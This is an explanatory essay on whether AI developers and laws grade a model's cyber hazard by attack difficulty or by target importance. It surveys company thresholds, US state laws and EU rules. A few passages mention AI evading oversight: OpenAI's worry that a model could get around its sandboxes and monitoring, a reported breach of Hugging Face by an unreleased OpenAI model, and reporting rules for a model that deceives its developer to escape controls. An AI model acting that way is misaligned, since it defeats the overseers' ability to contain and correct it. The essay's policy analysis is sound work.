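# Grading AI Cyber Hazard by Target or by Capability

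## What is graded when an AI model's cyber hazard is graded?

Large AI models can write software, and the same skill lets them find flaws in it. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June that AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own, including finding previously unknown flaws. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers like these test their models for cyber hazard, which is a model's potential to cause or enable harm through attacks on computer systems, leaving aside any safeguards around it.

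There are two natural ways to grade an AI model's cyber hazard. Capability-based grading ranks a model by the difficulty of the offensive tasks it can perform, so breaking into a well-defended company network without human help counts for more than writing a convincing scam email. Target-based grading ranks a model by the importance of the systems it could attack, so a power grid counts for more than a shop's website. The two methods often give the same grade, but when they differ, someone has to make an important choice between them.

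### What a grade sets off

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an approach that the Forum's members broadly share. A developer asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. If so, the developer adds safeguards and then asks whether the safeguarded model is fit to release or to train further. This "if-then" structure lets a company wait to build expensive protections until a model has the abilities that require them, while committing it in advance to act when one does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that without a trigger fixed in advance, decisions about safety measures tend to become ad hoc.

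The consequences of a cyber hazard grade range from mild to severe. The measures listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) include training a model to refuse harmful requests, screening inputs and outputs with automated classifiers, watching accounts for suspicious patterns, and releasing a model first to vetted security professionals. Malicious intent is hard to detect in security work, so a classifier will sometimes block an honest researcher, and small organisations may lack the staff to pass a strict vetting process. Grading a model too high therefore takes tools away from defenders, while grading it too low makes them available to attackers. Laws also attach duties to the grade, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents.

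*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that risk assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Its example of a risk that might be unacceptable is a system that can substantially help people conduct cyberattacks.

### Hazard, risk and thresholds

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, such as the number of deaths, the amount of money lost or the length of a service outage. A model can be a high hazard and a low risk, for instance if it can write dangerous attack code but only ten trusted testers have access to it.

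Developers' testing reflects this difference. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test a model's cyber abilities before adding safeguards, to find their maximum, and again afterward. Only the test without safeguards measures hazard in the sense used here.

A threshold is a limit that triggers specific actions when a model exceeds it. A tier is one step on a scale of hazard, and it determines the safeguards a developer must apply to any model on that step. Microsoft's scale, for example, has four tiers, from low to critical.

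No common scale of severity exists. The Frontier Model Forum says its members' frameworks focus on severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It compares this with the UK's National Risk Register, where an event counts as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

Most developers' thresholds depend in some form on uplift, which is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools already available. A model that explains how to scan a network for open ports adds little if free tools already do the scanning. But this baseline can shift as new models are released. If each new model is compared only with the last one, a series of small increases can add up to a large rise in danger without any model crossing a threshold. The Forum calls this "risk creep". Fixing the baseline at a past year avoids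 the problem, but it penalises a careful developer when less careful rivals have already released something equally dangerous.

### The vocabulary of an attack

Suppose a hospital runs a file server whose login page has a flaw, which security specialists call a vulnerability. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to make the server do something the hospital did not permit, such as release patient records. If the software's maker does not yet know of the flaw, no fix exists, and the flaw is called a zero-day.

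"Zero-day" is also used for other things. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* distinguishes the vulnerability, the exploit and the attack, and notes that the flaw becomes an "n-day" once it is public. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines only the attack. Its entry *zero day attack* describes one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. The change from zero-day to n-day matters a great deal for grading because an attacker can look up an n-day and hope that the hospital has not installed the fix, whereas finding a zero-day takes original research. Nearly every company in the Forum's 2026 survey treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker of danger.

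The hospital's file server is part of its information technology (IT), where an intruder can steal or lock up data. The computers that run its ventilation and door locks are operational technology (OT), which NIST's *operational technology* defines as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. An intruder in the OT can change what machinery does.

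### Criticality and hardness

A target's criticality is often confused with how well it is defended. Criticality is how much people depend on a system, whatever its defences. NIST lists four definitions of *criticality*, drawn from different standards, based on the consequences of a system's misbehaviour, the degree to which an organisation depends on it, or its importance to a goal. None of them includes how well the owner has protected the system.

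The other property is hardness. A hardened target is a system whose owner patches, monitors and configures it to resist attack, whatever the system is for. The glossary of OpenSSF (2025), an open-source software security foundation, describes the goal of hardening as shrinking the "attack surface", the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. It also cites a narrower definition from NIST, in which hardening means patching vulnerabilities and turning off unneeded services.

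Critical systems can be easier to attack than less critical ones, even though their owners have more to lose. Meserole singled out small and under-resourced operators in water, energy, health care and local government as having thin defences and outdated protocols. Many of them were safe partly because skilled attackers had better uses for their time. Meserole expects that to change as AI automates more of the work of an attack.

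The claim that a model "can break into hardened systems" describes its skill, while the claim that it "can disrupt a water supply" describes what is at stake without specifying how much skill the disruption takes. The water supply claim sounds more alarming but may be easier for a model to satisfy.

The word "critical" adds to the confusion because it has at least three uses in this field. Critical infrastructure is infrastructure that people cannot do without. A critical vulnerability is a flaw that gives an attacker a lot of power over software, whoever runs it. OpenAI and Microsoft also call their top hazard tier "Critical", and they define it largely by the model's skill.

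The two properties also change at different speeds. A utility can harden a control system in months, but the town it serves will still need water. Any grade that refers to hardened targets therefore depends on a standard that changes over time, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is little agreement on what counts as a security "best practice."

### Where the two gradings agree and disagree

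The table below sorts four invented cases by the difficulty of the attack and the criticality of its target. Difficulty here covers the whole attack, including its final effect, so it is a little broader than hardness. For example, an intruder might get into a water company's billing computers in minutes but still need an engineer's knowledge to do harm with the pumps.

| | Ordinary target | Critical target |
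|---|---|---|
| **Easy attack** | A model tries the factory password on a café's booking site and defaces the page. *Capability grade low, target grade low.* | A model tries the factory password on a small town's pump controller, which is open to the internet, and stops the water. *Capability grade low, target grade high.* |
| **Hard attack** | A model chains two zero-days to get past a games studio's monitoring and copies an unreleased game. *Capability grade high, target grade low.* | A model works its way through a grid operator's monitored network into the control systems and cuts power to a region. *Capability grade high, target grade high.* |

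Both gradings put the café at the bottom and the grid at the top, but they rank the pump and the games studio differently. A developer who grades only by capability would treat the pump attack as low-skill and apply light safeguards, even though the attack would cut off the town's water. Grading only by target would lead a developer to pay little attention to a model that can defeat good defences, because it stole only a game.

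The table makes the disagreement look more symmetrical than it is, because it sorts attacks, while a developer has to grade a model that can take part in many attacks. A model that can get past the studio's monitoring can almost certainly try a factory password on a pump too, and may well be able to attack a hospital with similar defences. The skill a model shows on one target is therefore much stronger evidence of what else it could reach than the importance of that target is.

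Target-based grading also works poorly for soft targets. If a single pump controller accepts its factory password, then almost any model "could attack a water supply", and the top grade goes to models that add nothing to what an unskilled person could already do. Counting only uplift removes some of these cases but not all, because a model that can try ten thousand controllers overnight helps an attacker even if each attempt is trivial. Meserole warned about this shift, and a scale based only on task difficulty can miss it.

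### Chance and damage

Risk combines probability with severity, and each grading can be understood as measuring one of them. Capability indicates the chance that an attack succeeds, and target indicates the damage if it does. Both measures are inexact. Capability also affects how many attacks people attempt, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. The damage to a given target also depends on things like backups and how quickly staff can switch to manual control.

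Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* against relying on capability alone. They expect capability tests to remain among the most important inputs, but argue that the same capability may be manageable in one context and intolerable in another, depending on the available mitigations and on who is attacking. Their breakdown of companies' published thresholds lists the targeting of infrastructure as a separate element, alongside the discovery of zero-days and the automation of whole attacks. Some companies therefore already grade by both target and capability, whether or not they intend to.

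### The Forum's four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum sorts thresholds in another way, by what a developer has to measure. Its 2025 and 2026 papers describe four kinds.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is the easiest kind of threshold to measure, and more computation has so far tended to produce more capable models. The Frontier Model Forum points out, however, that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and leave evaluators with too many harmless large models to assess. It recommends using compute only as a first filter.

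At the other extreme, a risk threshold is an explicit limit on the probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators set such limits, for example a maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk threshold applies directly to what people care about. But frontier AI lacks aviation's long records and well-understood failure modes, so the Forum thinks reliable estimates aren't yet possible.

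Capability thresholds lie between the two. They name an ability that would pose an unacceptable risk if the developer did nothing about it. They are closer to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk, and the Forum reports that they are the most common kind, in general and for cyber. Their stated weakness is that they can miss how people will use a system once it is out. (The Forum's members write these frameworks themselves, so its account of capability thresholds as an "effective compromise" is partly a description of what they already do.)

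An outcome threshold specifies a harmful result and scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause it. Testers then assess whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This ties the grade to real harm. It also works better for abilities that defenders need too, because the developer tries to prevent the scenario rather than the ability itself. However, scenarios that are both comprehensive and realistic are hard to write and to test.

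Target-based grading resembles outcome-based grading. "Could this model help someone shut down a water supply?" is a question about an outcome, and answering it involves the same problem of building a realistic test. But target-based grading is narrower, because it covers only outcomes in which a system that people depend on fails. Two of Meta's outcome thresholds can be met without such a failure. One is the automated takeover of a company network that follows security best practice, which is alarming because the network is hard to break into, whatever the company's business. The other is widespread economic damage from scams, which need not involve breaking into any important system.

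The distinction between capability and outcome is unclear in practice. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to uplift that brings "additional expected harm at severe scale". The Frontier Model Forum classifies this threshold as capability-based, whereas Anterola and colleagues classify it as outcome-based. They also observe that a model could reach OpenAI's "High" tier, which they classify as capability-based, without crossing DeepMind's threshold.

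## Do AI developers grade by capability or by target?

AI developers grade cyber hazard mostly by capability. The cyber thresholds that the largest developers publish depend mainly on the difficulty of an attack and the strength of the defences. A few thresholds also mention critical systems or critical infrastructure, but none of them requires the target to be important.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates the most advanced AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a safety policy for such models. Six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and the other six are Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The table below breaks down the thresholds of five Forum members. The sixth, Anthropic, has no cyber threshold in its main policy, so it needs separate discussion.

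The OpenAI rows come from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the Google DeepMind row from the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). For the other companies, the table uses the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026. The table leaves out Microsoft's Low and Medium tiers, which cover tasks such as gathering public information and partly automating phishing.

| Threshold | Task difficulty | Hardness of target | Criticality of target | Resulting harm |
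|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, High** | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations only | None | In the rationale: a larger volume of existing kinds of attack |
| **OpenAI, Critical** | Builds zero-day exploits of every severity without human help, or devises and executes a new attack strategy from a goal alone | "Hardened" | "Critical systems", for the zero-day route only | In the rationale: catastrophe through military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own |
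| **Google DeepMind, uplift level 1** | "Sufficient uplift"; no task named | None | None | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| **Meta, Cyber 1** | Automates a whole break-in | Best-practice protection | None; a corporate-scale network | The break-in itself |
| **Meta, Cyber 2** | Automates finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | Software that follows security best practice | None; "popular" software | None beyond the exploitation |
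| **Meta, Cyber 3** | Runs long-form scams at scale | None | None | Widespread economic damage |
| **Microsoft, High** | Helps a low-to-medium skilled attacker, for example with zero-day chains or complex malware | None | Critical infrastructure, as one included case | "Highly disruptive or destructive" attacks |
| **Microsoft, Critical** | Helps a novice exploit major flaws, or an expert execute new strategies | "Hardened", for the expert only | None | None |
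| **Amazon** | Helps a moderately skilled attacker find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | None | None | None |

Five of these nine thresholds refer to the target's defences. A model must beat good security to reach three of those five (OpenAI's Critical and Meta's first two). Only two of the nine refer to the target's importance, and a model could reach either without threatening an important system.

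Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, also combines the two ideas. Its policy refers to "breaking critical infrastructure", which is about the target, and to a tenfold fall in cost, which measures uplift and can apply to an attack on any target.

### Why the target drops out

Developers consider targets when they decide what to guard against. The Forum advises companies to begin threat modelling (working out who might attack what, and how) with the worst outcomes, and its first example is a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. The company then maps the steps of such an attack and looks for the ones that AI would make much easier. Those steps require skills, so the resulting threshold describes a skill. Google DeepMind similarly identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a level as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need for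 them.

OpenAI has another reason to grade by capability. It tracks a danger most closely only if the danger meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests whose results correspond closely to the potential for severe harm. A test of exploit-writing is much easier to build than a test of whether a model could black out a region.

This process tends to leave out easy attacks. A threat model for a town's water supply might well include a pump controller that still has its factory password. But that attack requires almost no skill, and a developer looking for a skill that separates dangerous models from harmless ones will pass over one that every model has.

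### Two thresholds that mix the ideas

OpenAI's Critical level is the clearest attempt to combine capability and target. A model can reach it by finding and building working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Only the first route requires the targets to be critical systems, so a model that invented its own way into a well-defended games studio could reach the top level by the second, even though no lives depend on the studio.

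In the first route, the word "critical" also makes the level harder to reach. The systems must be both hardened and critical, so a model that found zero-days in hardened office software, but not in the software that runs hospitals or grids, would not qualify. Someone who grades by target would instead require less skill where more is at stake. The factory-password attack on the pump would not count under either route.

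OpenAI doesn't define "critical systems" in the threshold, but its explanation of the danger refers to attackers "hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". Its discussion of the High level gives a reason for worrying about its own infrastructure. A model at that level that could also act on its own for long periods might get around the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring that OpenAI uses to contain it. OpenAI would then have trouble tracking every other risk. So a target can be important here even if the public doesn't depend on it.

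*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and objects to its focus on automation, since AI could massively help human attackers before it automates their work. The threshold's phrase "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" could indeed mean almost anything an attacker finds useful. The review also calls the Critical threshold "extremely high", but that complaint looks weaker now. Sixteen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical.

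Microsoft puts capability and target on different tiers. A model rated High gives meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, "including on critical infrastructure". The wording for Critical, the next tier up, mentions hardened targets but not infrastructure. This suggests that Microsoft doesn't rank models by what they could attack, since infrastructure would then belong at the top.

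The order of Microsoft's tiers is also less clear than it looks. A model can reach Critical by helping a low-skilled person identify and exploit "major vulnerabilities" in any system. Taken literally, this could place a model that helps a beginner break into a shop's website above one that helps a slightly better attacker shut down a hospital, though Microsoft presumably doesn't intend that.

### Outcomes without a public service

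Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, but in the first one it distinguishes the target, a corporate network, only by its defences, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A hospital or a water company would have been the natural choice if the aim had been to describe what society most needs to protect.

The threshold's second outcome is about zero-days in popular software. "Critical" here describes the flaws. "Popular" indicates how far an attack could spread, which comes closer to describing damage, because a flaw in widely used software exposes hospitals along with cafés. But a test of popularity would miss a power station's specialised control software, which many people depend on even though few organisations run it.

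Google DeepMind's single cyber level is the least detailed. It applies when a model provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't specify an attacker, task or target, although DeepMind's equivalent level for chemical and biological weapons does specify attackers with low to medium resources. Anterola and colleagues' label "outcome threshold" fits the cyber level better than the Forum's label "capability threshold", because the level is defined only by an amount of harm.

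An advantage of DeepMind's level is that it would apply if a model helped beginners disable thousands of poorly protected pump controllers and the expected harm was severe, even though no single attack was difficult. OpenAI's High level might also apply, because its wording covers removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks in general, but both of its examples are harder tasks.

The disadvantage of a threshold based on expected harm is that somebody has to estimate the harm. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. That matters more for this threshold than for one that describes a task, because outsiders can at least try the task themselves.

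DeepMind also has no cyber level below this one. In April 2026 it introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, and applied them to chemical and biological weapons and to risks from AI research and misaligned models. It may add others later. For now, a model that could help someone close a single hospital for a week would probably not reach any of DeepMind's cyber levels.

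### High at OpenAI, below the line at DeepMind

The two companies' thresholds can be far apart. Suppose a model can break into the networks of small accounting firms without human help. The firms install updates promptly and watch for intruders, so they are reasonably hardened. A criminal gang uses the model against 1,000 firms and extorts $20,000 from each.

The model has automated entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, so it meets OpenAI's High level, and OpenAI would require strong safeguards before releasing it. But the gang took only $20 million in total. DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale" in its cyber level, but the Forum usually sets severe harm at tens of billions of dollars. The gang would have to succeed against 500,000 firms to reach even $10 billion. On these numbers, the model does not cross DeepMind's threshold.

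The result could change even if the model stayed the same. Expected harm adds up across everyone who uses the model, so DeepMind's threshold would apply if hundreds of gangs adopted the same method. OpenAI's High threshold would already have applied. It is meant as an early warning, and its drawback is that it restricts some models that would never have caused a disaster.

OpenAI's level doesn't match its own definition of severe harm either. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the upper two of its three cyber tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical wording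 almost exactly. The main addition is a reference to help for "small organizations" in the middle tier.

OpenAI therefore uses the same descriptions of skill for amounts of damage that differ more than a hundredfold. If it had derived the skill level from the damage, so large a change in the damage would probably have changed the skill level too. A billion-dollar attack and a hundred-billion-dollar attack may well take much the same skill, but then the difference between them lies in what the attacker hits and how far the attack spreads, and OpenAI's tiers include very little about either.

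### Anthropic's cyber tiers and the revisions of 2026

Anthropic once came close to having a cyber threshold of the usual kind. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included cyber operations but left the threshold undecided. The Forum recorded the relevant ability as being able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The examples were all skills: building zero-day exploit chains and complex malware, and carrying out network intrusions that are hard to detect.

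Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped cyber from the thresholds. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons production, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but still none for cyber. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean things like existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Most cyberattacks, including one that causes a regional blackout, would fall well short of that, which may be partly why the policy omits cyber.

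Anthropic has moved cyber out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary document in which it sets out what it thinks best practice should be. Its tiers for cyber offence are now in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to satisfy California's AI transparency law. Anthropic describes the framework as a tiered system for "evaluating model capabilities" against each category of risk, so by its own account the tiers grade capability.

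Developers also separate the two in testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers cyber in a different section from the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The summary gives the threshold the model has reached for biological and chemical weapons, while for cyber it compares the model with earlier ones and concludes that its overall capabilities are the strongest of any model Anthropic had released.

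Anthropic has cyber safeguards even though its main policy has no cyber threshold. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different restrictions. Fable is for general use and blocks risky security tasks, while Mythos has looser limits and is available only to vetted users. When Anthropic redeployed the earlier Fable 5, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign.

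Anthropic mentions targets when it explains why this grading is necessary. The system card's example of cyber misuse is an attempt "to compromise critical public infrastructure", and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* refers to hospitals and the energy grid. Neither text sets a threshold based on these targets. Like its competitors, Anthropic is worried about attacks on infrastructure but grades models by capability.

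The other 2026 revisions have not tied the thresholds any more closely to targets. DeepMind's April update kept the cyber wording that the Forum had recorded in January. OpenAI may change more. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that the new framework should better reflect what future models can do and the environments they operate in. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and the security of its research systems, and it announced no plan to rank the systems that a model might attack.

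### What the developers agree on

The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' cyber thresholds are mostly variations on two ideas: a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and an AI system that executes a whole attack without human intervention. The Forum sees an "emerging consensus" here, and neither idea depends on what the attacker is after. Its list of the thresholds' main components includes an emphasis on well-protected targets but has no entry for important ones.

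The published wording supports the second idea better than the first. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all refer to automation. Only Microsoft specifies a low-skilled attacker, and Amazon's attacker has the equivalent of an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work, much more than a novice has. The two ideas may be equivalent in practice, because if a model can run an entire attack, its user's skill matters little.

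The Forum reports that frameworks generally don't discuss how expert, well-resourced groups might use a model, even though such groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical tier is a partial exception. The Forum also leaves open whether a little help to many novices should count the same way as a lot of help to one capable attacker. DeepMind's threshold would in principle include both kinds of help, because it concerns total expected harm. Amazon's wording concerns what one moderately skilled person could do.

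Even where the developers agree, they use words that have no agreed meaning. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" uplift, like the "meaningful" and "material" uplift in other thresholds, is subjective, and that this makes companies harder to compare. For example, if a model cut the time a novice needs to write a working exploit from ten days to six, one company could call that meaningful and add safeguards, while another could do nothing.

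It says much the same about "state of the art" security. OpenAI doesn't list the protections it means by "reasonably hardened", and neither does Microsoft for "hardened". Meta is slightly more specific, giving patches and multi-factor authentication as examples. The Forum suggests that the industry may need to agree on what uplift and good security mean. It also says it is unclear how much evidence should be enough to decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

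This is a significant problem for capability-based grading because more than half of the thresholds in the table mention hardness, and three depend on it entirely. Critical infrastructure, which the developers mostly leave out, at least has legal definitions.

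## Which of the two do laws and official codes use?

The state laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois define danger by how many people are hurt or how much property is lost, and don't use those definitions of critical infrastructure. Two US presidents have instead referred to what a model can do. The European Union judges danger mainly by a model's capability before release, and by a mix of targets and outcomes after harm has occurred.

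A definition can trigger duties before release, such as testing a model or publishing a safety framework, or it can trigger a report after something has gone wrong. A monetary threshold works well for reports because someone can add up the losses, but before release the developer has to predict them.

### Capability in Washington, infrastructure in Sacramento

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples was a model that enables powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets.

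The order used a capability definition. Although the definition referred to targets, the criterion was how many there were, so a model that could break into thousands of ordinary businesses would have qualified. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so the order graded hazard rather than risk.

In practice the order relied on training compute. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

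California's SB 1047 instead graded cyber hazard mainly by target. Its list of "critical harms" included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would debilitate the state's security, economy, public health or safety. The bill covered models that carried out such an attack or gave someone precise instructions for one. A separate entry covered equally large harm from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, whatever the target.

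SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. The law firm Goodwin describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53 in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### What SB 53 counts

SB 53, in force since January 2026, no longer names infrastructure in its definitions. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The one that concerns cyber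 is carrying out an attack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

The legislature also removed a capability term. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that folds the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

The requirement that the model act alone may matter more than the loss of the word "infrastructure". SB 53 covers a model that gives a person "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it has no equivalent clause for cyberattacks. If a skilled criminal directs a model through every stage of an attack, the attack falls outside the cyber clause, however much the model helped. Most developers' thresholds depend on uplift to a human attacker, which mostly doesn't count under this clause. SB 53 also doesn't define "meaningful", so it's unclear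 whether the clause covers an attack in which the attacker gives a model a goal and checks on it the next morning.

The attack's difficulty is irrelevant. An unsupervised model that shut off a city's water by trying factory passwords would be covered if more than 50 people were seriously injured.

SB 53 includes a version of the uplift test. It exempts information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad, general-purpose kind of model that the law covers). A developer therefore can't excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same answer. At least in this exemption, the legislature avoided the "risk creep" that comes from comparing each new model with the last.

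The law does use capability in the duties that apply before release. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds may have several tiers. The legislature chose the outcome and left each developer to determine which capabilities could lead to it. Anthropic endorsed the law partly because it preserves "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures".

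### New York and Illinois follow California

New York began with a stronger law. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. As in SB 53, a cyberattack counted only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention.

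The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, replaced this text with California's definition. The new definition is slightly broader because the casualty figure fell from 100 people to more than 50. The bill also dropped the ban, which made the duty attached to the definition much weaker. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois copied the definition as well. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls it "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors must report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow the developer's own framework. The law does not specify how dangerous a model's cyber skills may be before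 a threshold should apply.

The three states differ more on reporting. California allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three, developers normally have to report a cyberattack only when a catastrophic risk has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can be reportable before that point, as can some thefts or losses of control that injure someone.

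### Europe's two definitions

The European Union separates the two jobs more clearly. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code lists cyber offence among the risks that developers must assess before releasing their most capable models. It describes this as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure and other critical systems.

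Critical systems are only an example in the Code's description, so an attack on other systems can qualify if it is large and sophisticated enough. The rest of the description covers uplift, which means lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact they can achieve, for instance by automating the discovery of flaws. Every developer that signs the Code is also expected to define its risk tiers by model capabilities, though it may add other measures. California permits such tiers but does not require them.

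After harm, the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" applies. It covers an incident that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One injured person can be enough, and there is no minimum sum. Neither the model's skill nor whether a human directed it matters.

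The Code gives developers two days to make a first report if critical infrastructure has suffered serious and irreversible disruption, but ten days if someone has died. These deadlines are the clearest case of target-based grading in any of these texts, and they grade events rather than models.

### Washington returns to capability

The US government returned to grading by capability in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

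This makes a model's measured cyber skill the official trigger, so officials don't have to wait for an attack or predict its damage. However, the framework attached to the threshold is voluntary. Another law firm, Skadden, advises developers to plan for government access of up to 30 days before release (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). CBS News reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the threshold is sensible or compare it with the ones developers use.

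Six companies made five dated commitments in the White House accord of September 2026, and none of the five defines cyber hazard or gives a threshold for it. Stan (2026) lists them all in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. One is to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Since the standards are internal, each company could write a different definition or none. The companies are also due to publish a roadmap by the end of December, which will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026).

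### A hospital network closes for two weeks

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a regional hospital network. The model finds a flaw in the network's remote login software and writes an exploit for it. The criminal directs each stage of the break-in, then locks the patient records and demands a ransom. The hospitals close for two weeks and the losses come to $300 million. Ambulances have to drive further, but nobody can prove that a patient died as a result.

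| Text | What decides | When it applies | Does the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** (revoked) | Automated exploitation of flaws in many targets | Before release | Depends on what else the model can do |
| **SB 1047** (vetoed) | Critical infrastructure, plus mass casualties or $500 million | Before release | No |
| **RAISE Act, 2025 version** (replaced) | 100 people or $1 billion, with the model acting alone | Before release and after harm | No, though it might have required a report |
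| **SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315** | More than 50 people or $1 billion, with the model acting alone | Before release and after harm | No |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Before release | Probably the kind of risk it describes |
| **EU AI Act** | Serious harm to health or property, or irreversible disruption of infrastructure | After harm | Probably |
| **Executive Order 14409** | Classified measure of cyber capability | Before release, voluntary | Unknown |

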